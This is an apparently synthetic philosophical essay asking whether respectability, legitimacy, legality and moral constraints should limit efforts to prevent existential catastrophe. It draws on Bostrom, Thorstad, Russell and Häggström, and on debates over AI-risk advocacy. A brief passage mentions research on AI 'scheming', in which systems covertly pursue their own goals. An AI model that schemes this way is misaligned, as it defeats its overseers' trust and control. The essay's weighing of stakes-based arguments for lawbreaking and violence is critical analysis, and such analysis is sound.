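# Should respectability or institutional legitimacy limit what people do to prevent an existential catastrophe?

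## The question and the distinctions it needs

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its prospects, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and advanced AI. People who believe one of these is coming have to decide how far they may go to stop it, and in particular whether to keep to actions that look respectable and that the proper institutions have approved. Ethics and political philosophy have no settled answer.

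The argument for ignoring such limits is that if everyone may die, it hardly matters whether the action that prevents it looks respectable or has official authorisation. On this view, reputations and institutions are worth having because of what they do for people, so letting humanity die out to avoid embarrassment or to respect a committee's jurisdiction would defeat their purpose. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1961), in *Civil disobedience*, came close to this position on nuclear weapons. He called it "an imperative duty" to make the danger known by "whatever means are at our command".

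The phrase "the action that prevents it" assumes success. In practice, people choose among actions that may lower a risk by an amount they must guess, and that may also raise it. Russell quoted the scientist and novelist Charles Snow, who had said in December 1960 that it was a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at the most. No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident in those ten years. Snow was wrong to call it a certainty, though the danger may still have been grave.

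### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an early definition that much of the later literature builds on. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims could recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom calls such risks "endurable", but adds that this does not make them acceptable.

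*Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on this way of thinking, objects that genocide is then by definition not an existential risk. This is a correct reading of Bostrom, who lists genocide as a local terminal risk. He defines existential risks by their effect on humanity's whole future, which leaves out much of what makes an act evil. Anyone who thought that only existential stakes could excuse breaking the law would have to condemn those who broke it to hide people from a genocide.

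Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) treats his definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent and explains why people keep proposing others. Extinction is a fairly clear notion, but humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so a definition based on extinction has to specify premature extinction. Even then, it misses cases that seem about as bad. For example, the survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level forever, or a world dictatorship might make itself permanent.

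Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She would accept 90% or 50% as a large fraction. If a catastrophe were instead whatever in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody could be sure on the day a dictatorship took over whether one had happened, because the regime might fall within a year. Defining a catastrophe as the loss of "potential" has a different problem if potential means the best future still possible. Greaves imagines a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future remains as good as it was, yet almost everything worth hoping for has gone. She also considers requiring that the loss be permanent, which would exclude an enormous but brief episode of suffering.

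The definition of existential catastrophe affects the argument about limits in two ways. First, people of very different politics can agree on what counts as extinction, but they are more likely to disagree about what counts as a drastic loss of potential, because that depends on what a good future would be. Someone who overrides a parliament to prevent such a loss also imposes their view of a good future. Second, the wider definition counts permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. A government that seized unlimited power to prevent extinction could therefore cause another kind of existential catastrophe, so defenders of constitutional limits can also appeal to existential stakes.

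### Irreversibility and expected value

Bostrom's main reason for treating existential risks separately is that nobody can manage them by trial and error. Societies developed their safety rules for fires, epidemics and car accidents by living through many of them. He concludes that people "cannot necessarily rely" on institutions and moral norms that developed around other dangers, and that they must be willing to make moral as well as economic sacrifices before anything has gone wrong. This is a serious reason to distrust the usual channels, because an agency that improves its rules after each accident can't do so after one that destroys it.

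But someone who acts outside institutional channels gets no practice either. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. Risk in his sense depends on what people have reason to believe at the time, and he is surely right that they have nothing else to base a decision on. So someone could reasonably do lasting harm to prevent a catastrophe that was never possible.

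An expected death toll doesn't capture the irreversibility of extinction. Suppose that a dam will certainly fail and kill 8,000 people, and that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in each case. Engineers can inspect other dams after the failure, but if the experiment goes wrong, nobody will be left to respond and no future generations will live. The figure of 8,000 leaves out the loss of those future lives. How much that loss adds is a question for the argument from the stakes, but concern for future people is only one reason to care about existential catastrophe. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists five that Ord discusses: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's cosmic significance.

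Now suppose that some protesters can stop the experiment by breaking the law, causing 100 expected deaths. By this arithmetic they should, because they would save a net 7,900 lives in expectation. Suppose instead that the break-in has only an even chance of working. If it fails, the experimenters rush out a version with a risk of three in a million, which adds 16,000 expected deaths. The break-in would then save 4,000 lives in expectation, but lose 8,000 through the rushed experiment and 100 through the break-in itself, for a net loss of 4,100. The stakes are the same in both cases, and in the second they increase the damage from a misjudgement.

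### Four limits on action

The plain claim refers to looking respectable and being officially authorised. Those phrases cover at least four separate standards, and a person can breach any one while meeting the others.

A person is respectable when their profession, the public or officials see them as serious, moderate and worth listening to. A physicist who tells a public meeting that a routine experiment could destroy the planet may quickly lose respectability among her colleagues, who find the idea absurd and stop inviting her to things. But she has not broken a law, made a decision that belonged to somebody else, or wronged anybody. Russell expected this treatment and worse, writing that he would not be surprised to spend his last years in a lunatic asylum.

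Legality is conformity with the law in force. Imagine a doctor in a country under a military junta who publishes the true figures for an epidemic after the junta has made them a state secret. She commits a crime, even though her profession admires her for it, she harms no one, and the junta had no right to her obedience.

Legitimacy is the moral right of an institution to decide and to be obeyed. Philosophers disagree about where this right comes from, but an institution can lack it even when its action is legal, respected and harmless. Suppose an eminent academy of sciences, whose members elect one another, releases reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. No law forbids this, the profession approves, and the particles injure nobody. The academy has still settled a question for the whole world without any right to do so. People may believe that an academy has this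 right when it does not. Their belief is called perceived legitimacy, and it can affect whether a plan works without making the plan legitimate.

Moral constraints are rules against treating people in certain ways, such as killing the innocent, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. An act can violate these constraints even if it is respectable, legal and ordered by a government with a general right to rule. For example, if an elected government passed a valid law ordering lethal experiments on prisoners, and distinguished doctors supported it, the experiments would still be murder.

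Russell's article attacks several of these limits with separate arguments, though he ran them together. The first was about legality. Against those who said that lawbreaking is never right in a democracy, he recalled that the victors of the Second World War had punished Germans for obeying the law when it commanded atrocities. The second was about moral constraints. He said that he knew of no logic to prove that a democratic government cannot command atrocious actions, or that disobeying such commands is wrong. The third was about legitimacy. Citizens have little time to study difficult questions, he wrote, and officials, technical advisers and the press were misleading them about nuclear weapons. The Prime Minister had announced that there would be no war by accident, although flights of geese had repeatedly been mistaken for Russian missiles, as had the moon at least once.

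One can accept everything he says about the Germans and still think the British government had a right to decide where to base submarines. The charge that officials misled the public is more damaging, because consent counts for less when it is based on false information. But that charge seems mainly to support telling the public the truth, which is legal. Russell answered that the press had grown used to the lawful Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and was losing interest, so campaigners had to add actions that newspapers were sure to report. The editors of the *New Statesman* printed his article with a note rejecting both his assumptions and his tactics "in present circumstances".

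### A range of actions

Five kinds of action come up often in these disputes. The table shows how each usually relates to the four limits in a country whose government has a real right to rule.

| Action | Respectability | Legitimacy | Legality | Moral constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt speech | Often costs it | Keeps to it | Keeps to it | Keeps to them, if honest |
| Work outside recognised institutions | Sometimes costs it | Keeps to it until the group starts deciding for others | Usually keeps to it | Usually keeps to them |
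| Nonviolent lawbreaking | Usually costs it | In dispute | Breaks it | Usually keeps to them |
| Violence by private people | Destroys it | Breaches it | Breaks it | Normally breaches them |
| A government exceeding its authority | May keep it | Breaches it | Breaks or stretches it | Depends on what the government does |

The argument about blunt speech is mostly about what works. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI. In a Harvard talk reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he compared AI systems to crabs that begin to show progress. He advised his audience to worry before the crabs won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then showed them headlines about language models that had won some. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who fear extinction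 should say so, even in policy work. His advice concerns the content of what they say, and he concedes that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

His main example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had asked for too little, so politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the episode is consistent with both readings. Neither thought it would have been *wrong* to mention extinction.

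Work outside recognised institutions can be respectable. In 1955 Russell and Albert Einstein drew up a warning about nuclear war, and Einstein signed it in the last week of his life. Russell says in *A statement on nuclear weapons* that he then approached scientists in both East and West and brought the result to the attention of the powerful governments. Russell and Einstein acted on their own initiative, and they left all decisions to those who already had the authority to make them.

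By 1961 Russell had moved on to nonviolent lawbreaking. The Committee of 100, the British group that organised the protests, issued a leaflet whose title, *Act or Perish* (1960), nearly states the plain claim. In a declaration that Russell also signed, John, Scott and colleagues (1961) accused the nuclear powers of threatening "the entire human race with extinction", called on scientists to refuse weapons work and announced a campaign of "non-violent civil disobedience".

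Russell gave two justifications for such a campaign, and they have different implications for legitimacy. He first described lawbreaking as "a means of propaganda" that would get facts to the public, who could then make up their own minds. Later in the same article he hoped that a vast movement would "compel the so-called statesmen" to change course. A protest that informs voters leaves the decision with them and their representatives, but protesters who make government impossible until it gives way take over the decision and then need to explain why it should be theirs.

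Governments can also go beyond their authority, at home or abroad. Bostrom discusses a state that insists on developing microscopic self-replicating machines that could destroy all life, and refuses any regulation. He holds that other states should then strike first, despite the normal prohibition on violating sovereignty. But failure to act must carry a high probability of existential catastrophe, persuasion must have failed, and the force must be no greater than necessary. The people of the offending country may also be due compensation. He calls his general principle, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, only a rule of thumb, because there are other moral objectives. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that answers his later work, is more sceptical of emergency power. It argues that a system of total surveillance would probably do more harm than good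 even if people knew that a catastrophic technology was coming.

So a person who rejects one limit doesn't necessarily reject the rest. Even if it is foolish to keep quiet about extinction for fear of ridicule, it doesn't follow that people may burgle a laboratory, much less kill those who work there. The consequences of being mistaken also differ between these actions. A speaker has to convince somebody before anything changes, and her listeners may have better information than she does. A bomber can act without anyone's agreement, and no one can reverse the result. Governments can do more harm than either, and may still be in office when the mistake is discovered.

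The size of the danger also doesn't determine which action to take. Many commentators have claimed that between 1945 and 1948 Russell advocated war against the Soviet Union, to force it into a world government and so prevent a later war of total nuclear annihilation. Ray Perkins reviewed the record in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* and found that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war. Some thirteen years after that period, Russell was asking people to join nonviolent demonstrations to prevent the same catastrophe.

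## The argument from the stakes

It takes several steps to get from a possible catastrophe to permission for a particular act. Written out, the argument is:

1. An existential catastrophe would be vastly worse than any ordinary harm.
2. This action would make one less likely.
3. The costs of breaching the limit are small compared with the benefit of that lower probability.
4. So the limit should give way.

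The argument from the stakes can be made against limits set by respectability, legitimacy, legality or morality. It is easy to accept for respectability, since a scientist who loses a few invitations has lost very little. But if the catastrophe is bad enough, the harm done by any act looks small beside it, and the argument applies equally to a massacre and a rude speech. How quickly the argument reaches that point depends on whose lives one counts.

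### Future lives and present lives

One version of the argument counts future lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad quotes a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom supposes that humanity never leaves Earth and that a population of one billion lasts for another billion years. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds.

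On these figures, hardly any ordinary loss matters. Killing a million people to achieve that tiny reduction in risk would still be a net gain of 99 million lives. Bostrom's rule of thumb doesn't commit him to such an act, but the calculation alone doesn't rule it out.

The other version counts only people who are alive now. The moral philosopher William MacAskill gave figures for it in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025). The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which roughly means that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth $10,000 to each of them. MacAskill puts the total at over $1 trillion, and with some 340 million Americans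 it comes to about $3.4 trillion. He was describing how much people would want to reduce such risks if they believed in them, and he did not use the figure to excuse breaking rules.

Two people in the discussion doubted that the official value of a life can be applied to a catastrophe this large. One observed that governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that the US would spend far more than $10 million per person to free hostages, and that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. These are good objections to the dollar total, but they don't affect the number of deaths. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would still prevent 340,000 expected deaths in the United States and about 8 million worldwide.

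A person's willingness to pay also shows only what she would give up herself. An American who would spend $10,000 on a safer world hasn't agreed to let a stranger break into her workplace for the same purpose.

### The president and the lunatic

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström illustrated where counting future lives might lead. He imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president of credible evidence that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who he is or where in Germany to find him. A president who accepted Bostrom's reasoning and did the arithmetic might order a nuclear assault to kill everyone in Germany.

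Germany has about 84 million people. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times as many as the attack would kill. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, removing the risk saves 8,000, and the attack is absurd. So the monstrous conclusion comes from the version of the first premise that adds up future lives.

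The president also needs the other two premises. He assumes that the attack would remove the whole risk and add none. Häggström replies that destroying Germany would damage international stability and raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million. This is surely right, but Häggström wonders whether world leaders could be trusted to see it. The president also treats 84 million killings as a harm to be weighed against a benefit. Häggström rejects this too, holding that there are some things nobody may do, however much future value is at stake. Whether this moral constraint has exceptions is a separate question.

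The probability is doubtful because no intelligence service could tell whether a lunatic had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an existential catastrophe. There is presumably someone equally alarming in the United States.

Critics have used the example against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*, Häggström confirms that he generally agrees with longtermism and meant the example as a warning about how not to apply it. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to one of those critics, points out that people have long raised the same objection against every form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results. That is a fair defence of longtermism, which can rest on other moral views, but a weaker defence of the argument from the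 stakes, which in this form rests only on the results of the breach.

### Whether high risk makes prevention more valuable

One can challenge the first premise by asking how anyone knows that humanity's survival is desirable, as Bergström (2016) does in a review of Häggström's book. He argues that evolution may explain why most people think it is, but that this wouldn't show they are right. The challenge mainly weakens the version that counts future lives. A person can doubt that the species ought to continue, or hold that creating extra happy people doesn't make the world better, and still think it terrible for 8 billion people to be killed.

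Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. His *High risk, low reward* argues that, for the long future, reducing extinction risk is not more valuable when the risk is higher, though it seems obvious that it would be. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction per century, which is assumed to be constant. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v/r*. With a 20% risk per century, for example, that is the value of five centuries. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through it by *fr*. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v/r*, which equals *fv* regardless of *r*.

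The risk level cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. If one compares equal numbers of percentage points, pessimism even lowers the value of reducing risk. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for taking one point off a 2% risk, because the people saved in the second case can expect a longer future.

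This undermines Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives. As Thorstad points out, Bostrom's one in a hundred million is a cut in the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay at about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. If the risk is instead 20% in every century, with a billion people per century, surviving this one is worth five billion lives on average. Cutting this century's risk by one in a hundred million would then save 50 lives on average.

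Removing one danger also leaves people exposed to the others. Thorstad examines a model of a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. The model's most favourable estimates put the programme's cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When he added a total existential risk of 20% per century, those estimates rose to between $50 and $200.

The value goes back up if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If it is worth n² times as much, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. The value would become astronomical again if we are in a "time of perils", meaning that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's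 risk from 20% to 18% on that assumption.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short, and it has to be possible to eliminate almost all of the risk. *High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect this: humanity will grow wiser, richer societies will spend more on safety, and settlers on other planets will survive a catastrophe on Earth. Thorstad finds all of them too weak. For example, a lasting union of all nations might make governments take existential risk some twenty times more seriously, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than that. Space settlement would protect people from asteroids, but much less from an engineered disease that could travel with them. He leaves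 aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, which is a large omission for readers who expect AI to determine how that period ends.

Thorstad argues that the astronomical figures depend on a forecast about distant centuries, so anyone who cites them to justify breaching a serious limit has to defend that forecast. But he concedes that he has little to say against measures that the benefits to people now alive would justify on their own. Those benefits could be large, because half a century of life for everyone is tiny only compared with Bostrom's billion years.

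### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Even if a long future for humanity is achievable, one might refuse to let a tiny chance of it outweigh everything else. The opposite view, called fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome can be better than the certainty of a decent one.

MacAskill, in Tremlett's symposium, imagines a very large and happy population living free of war on a restored Earth. It never spreads beyond the solar system and ends in about five billion years. Humanity could in principle affect roughly 10²² stars. If value simply adds up, this society has less than a 10²²th of the value of an ideal civilisation spread across all of them. A gamble with one chance in 10²² of the larger civilisation, and near-term extinction otherwise, would then be better than the society on Earth. MacAskill finds this "wild". He is also reluctant to accept a gamble with a 90%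 chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society twenty times the size, even though neither probability is tiny.

These gambles are particularly awkward for the argument from the stakes. Someone who would break any rule to prevent extinction because the future is so large should, by the same reasoning, accept almost certain extinction for a slim chance of an even larger future.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, and rejecting it also has problems. A series of gambles shows its appeal. Saving a million lives for certain seems worse than a 99% chance of saving two million, which seems worse than a 98% chance of saving four million, and so on, with the chance falling by a hundredth of itself and the number of lives doubling at each step. After 1,375 steps the chance is just under one in a million. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself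 an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving a million people for certain. Anyone who disagrees must name a step at which a slightly smaller chance of saving twice as many lives stops being better, or deny that a series of improvements is itself an improvement. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas treat this as a paradox to which every solution has a serious drawback. MacAskill also says that views on which extra value counts for less and less have bad problems of their own, and that he has no positive view he is excited about.

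Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, human decisions can create only a finite amount of value. This would rule out infinite payoffs, which can swamp any calculation however small their probability, but not MacAskill's gamble, whose prize is finite. A person who justifies breaking a rule by a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is therefore also relying on one side of an unsettled dispute in decision theory.

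### Knowing what an action does

The premise that the action lowers the risk may be the weakest of the three. Thorstad cites an estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved. But *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and other leading pessimists think research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea. Miners and armed forces would probably use the technology, and their uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

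The odds of helping and harming can also be nearly even. Imagine an activist who thinks a break-in has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by one point. On average, the break-in lowers the risk by 0.02 points, which saves 1.6 million of the people now alive in expectation. If the chances are actually reversed, it kills 1.6 million in expectation. The case for the break-in therefore depends on her being able to tell a 51% chance from a 49% chance, and it's doubtful that anyone can do this for a sequence of events that has never happened before.

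She can correctly reply that lawful actions and doing nothing have uncertain effects too. Doubt about consequences therefore favours keeping to a limit only if breaches backfire more often than lawful actions do, or are harder to put right.

### When the danger is 10%

Many people who worry about existential catastrophe think its probability is far above one in a million. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* cites Ord's estimate of one in six for this century and suggests that good policies might cut existential risk by 1 to 10%. In Tremlett's symposium, guesses about the extinction of intelligent life this century ran from much less than 1% to about 90%, though some participants answered slightly different questions. MacAskill guessed 1 to 5% for passing a point of no return.

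If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, several of the objections no longer apply. Acting on a one-in-ten chance isn't fanatical, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. The case for acting also doesn't depend on counting future generations or valuing the species for its own sake, since a 10% chance of everyone's death means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. This makes Thorstad's models matter less, since they concern how much the distant future adds to the stakes.

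The case of Häggström's president then becomes harder to answer. If the lunatic has a 10% chance of success, an attack that kills 84 million people prevents 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future lives. At a probability of about 1%, the attack would kill as many people as it would be expected to save. Häggström's reply about nuclear war is also weaker, because the attack would now defeat its own purpose only if it raised the risk of extinction by more than ten percentage points. An all-out nuclear assault in the middle of Europe might do that, but it is no longer obvious that it would.

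The strongest objection is doubt about the action's effect. The argument depends on how much the action reduces the danger, and a danger of 10% doesn't mean that an action would reduce it by ten percentage points. One protester who breaks into one laboratory may reduce the danger by one in a billion. That saves eight people in expectation, and the death of a guard during the break-in would be significant by comparison. If she counts 10¹⁶ future lives to give the reduction more weight, she brings back all the objections to relying on tiny probabilities. She can't use the estimate of 1 to 10% either, because the example given for it was robust arms control, which governments have to agree on and carry out.

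The president could also ask the German government for a police search. If the search reduced the danger from 10% to below 1%, his own calculation would no longer support the attack. If it reduced the danger only to 5%, the calculation would still support killing everyone in Germany, and he would need some other reason not to do it.

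## Respectability as evidence and as influence

Respectability is the easiest limit to override, because a speaker who merely looks foolish has harmed nobody. But people care about it for different reasons. A biologist who fears an engineered pandemic may keep quiet to protect her friendships and her job. She may take her colleagues' ridicule as a sign that she has made a mistake. Or she may need their good opinion to persuade them of anything.

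High stakes easily outweigh her comfort and career. Even a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction is worth a lot of professional awkwardness. Morality may not require her to ruin her family for this, but that would only excuse her silence, without making it wrong to speak out.

The stakes can't outweigh evidence in the same way. If her colleagues have found an error in her model of how the disease spreads, it remains an error however many people would die if she were right. Higher stakes do make it more important that officials listen to her, so even someone who cares only about preventing the catastrophe has a reason to look respectable.

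### The smoke-filled room

People sometimes ignore danger because others look calm. In an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, students filled in questionnaires in a small room while smoke came in through a wall vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms, only 10% did. When three genuine participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

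Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. His essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", was announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He thought the students were less afraid of wasting effort than of looking foolish. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and that he could not recall one that had turned out to be a real fire. People leave anyway, he explained, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, and that people who waited for one would act too late or never.

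But embarrassment may not explain the result. Some of the students who stayed later said that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, so they may really have concluded from the calm around them that it was harmless. *Bystander Apathy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, gives another standard explanation, that everyone hopes somebody else will take responsibility. If the students did infer safety from the others' calm, their mistake was to treat that calm as independent evidence. The actors would have looked calm whatever came through the vent, and in the groups of three each participant was watching two people who were watching him.

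Bystanders also intervene more readily in other settings. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts, in which somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and most often when there were the most bystanders. Each bystander may still have been timid, since fifteen people who each had a 15% chance of stepping in would produce an intervention 91% of the time. In the smoke-filled room, however, groups did worse than single students, probably because smoke from a vent could be many things, while a fight is obvious. A possible existential catastrophe is more like the smoke, because it too is open to different interpretations.

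The burden of responding matters too. A student who reports smoke only asks somebody to take a look, and an office worker who obeys a false alarm loses ten minutes. The experiment therefore gives good reason to tell people about a danger, but little reason to shut down an industry before anyone has checked whether the danger is real.

### When ridicule is evidence

Experts' ridicule of a warning is evidence about the danger only if they react differently to true and false warnings. Suppose that a warning of doom has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that experts ridicule 90% of false warnings and 50% of true ones. Their ridicule lowers the chance to about 6%. If they would ridicule 90% of warnings either way, perhaps because nobody dares to disagree with colleagues, the chance stays at 10%. Neither figure is low enough to ignore when the outcome is extinction. But one in ten is a generous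 starting point. If the chance started at one in 10,000, ridicule from experts with the 90% and 50% rates would lower it to about one in 18,000.

Most prophecies of doom deserve little credence at first. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that the world would end on 21 October 2011, and some of his followers gave up their jobs and savings. Scientists were right to take no notice. But respectable people make such mistakes too. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer, partly because farmers learned to grow much more food. Ehrlich had recommended compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed, a policy that would have wronged a great many people to prevent something that didn't happen.

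So a professor's standing is a poor substitute for knowing whether anyone has checked the argument. Scientists usually have their arguments checked through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to examine a paper before publishing it. Many researchers who worry about AI don't wait for peer review. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, explains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. He compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. He and his colleagues can instead post their work on a preprint server, or on LessWrong, a web forum where other researchers quickly respond.

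They may not lose much by this, because peer review in computer science is often bad. Reviewers work unpaid, and enough of them hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. But Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the research in question, describes mistakes that outsiders are well placed to catch. Language researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compare studies of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. Most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected AGI soon. Like the groups of three in the smoke-filled room, people in a close community judge danger partly by how others react. In this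 community the others are already worried, so their reactions can make a danger seem greater than it is.

Lack of time also only partly explains why researchers outside academia don't publish in the usual places. David Krueger, an AI professor, has listed the reasons they tend to give him: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write such papers, or they are too busy and nobody wants to. Only the last is about time. Urgency is a good reason to publish before review is finished, but it's hardly a reason to avoid review, since a researcher can post a paper today and submit it tomorrow.

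### Spending a reputation

Even a true, well-supported warning needs an audience. In 1958 the social psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that groups grant their members "idiosyncrasy credits", which members earn by being useful and following the group's norms, and spend by departing from those norms. In a later experiment, Hollander placed a confederate who was nearly always right in groups of engineering students. The students followed the confederate more readily if he had kept to their procedures at first than if he had broken them from the start.

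Effective altruists call a version of this idea "weirdness points", a phrase Peter Wildeford popularised in 2014. Each strange opinion makes listeners take a speaker less seriously, so someone with an important one should dress conventionally and keep quiet about the unimportant ones. This is sensible advice for getting the important opinion taken seriously, but it gives no reason to hide that opinion.

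It can still be right to wait. Suppose an adviser has a 10% chance of persuading a minister today, and would have a 30% chance after five years spent building a reputation. If there is a 50% chance that the minister's decision will still be open by then, waiting gives her a 15% chance of success, so she should wait. If the chance that it will still be open is only 30%, waiting gives her a 9% chance of success, so she should speak now. An adviser who can't say when she would use her reputation, or for what, is probably protecting her career.

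Hollander's theory concerns one person's standing, but a speaker can also make it safer for others to speak. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a "respectability cascade". An idea starts among people with little standing to lose. Once they have said it, slightly more respectable people can repeat it with less risk, and so on up to those with the most to lose. *Respectability cascade*, an entry in an index to his writing, traces the term to May 2021.

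A cascade can depend on one person. Imagine ten officials who all privately fear a catastrophe. One will say so regardless, another will once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. If the official who needed one colleague to go first needed two instead, only one official would speak, although all ten would still fear a catastrophe. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this kind of model in 1978. It implies that a blunt speaker may achieve nothing or a great deal, and may be unable to tell which in advance. It also implies that the tenth official's statement is weak evidence, because she was following the other nine.

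Seeking respectability also has drawbacks for a movement. The historian Evelyn Brooks Higginbotham coined the phrase "politics of respectability" in *Righteous Discontent* (1993) to describe how Black Baptist women in the decades around 1900 promoted thrift, temperance and good manners, partly to refute racist stereotypes and claim equal rights. This gave them a position from which to protest, but it also led them to police the conduct of poorer Black people, and it could suggest that people must earn their rights by behaving well.

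People can be respectable in this sense and still break the law. In 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested fifteen-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat, nine months before they arrested Rosa Parks. Local leaders built their boycott around Parks because they expected the public to find her more sympathetic. People who warn of extinction are not usually demanding rights that others deny them, so the worry about injustice mostly doesn't apply to them. They still face the tactical problem, because a group that adopts its audience's standards may become unable to tell that audience anything new.

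### The case for bluntness

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this has happened to people who work on AI policy. He argues that listeners notice shame, so they learn to dismiss a speaker who seems embarrassed by her own fears. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) wiping out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

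Softening a warning can also change which policies people support in response. An official who has heard only about the risk from terrorists will want restrictions on dangerous information, which would do little about an AI system that nobody can control.

Soares's main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it in public. The sample is small, and an endorsement on a book jacket doesn't commit anyone to a policy. One would expect private praise and public silence early in a respectability cascade, but politicians may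 also praise a book privately out of politeness.

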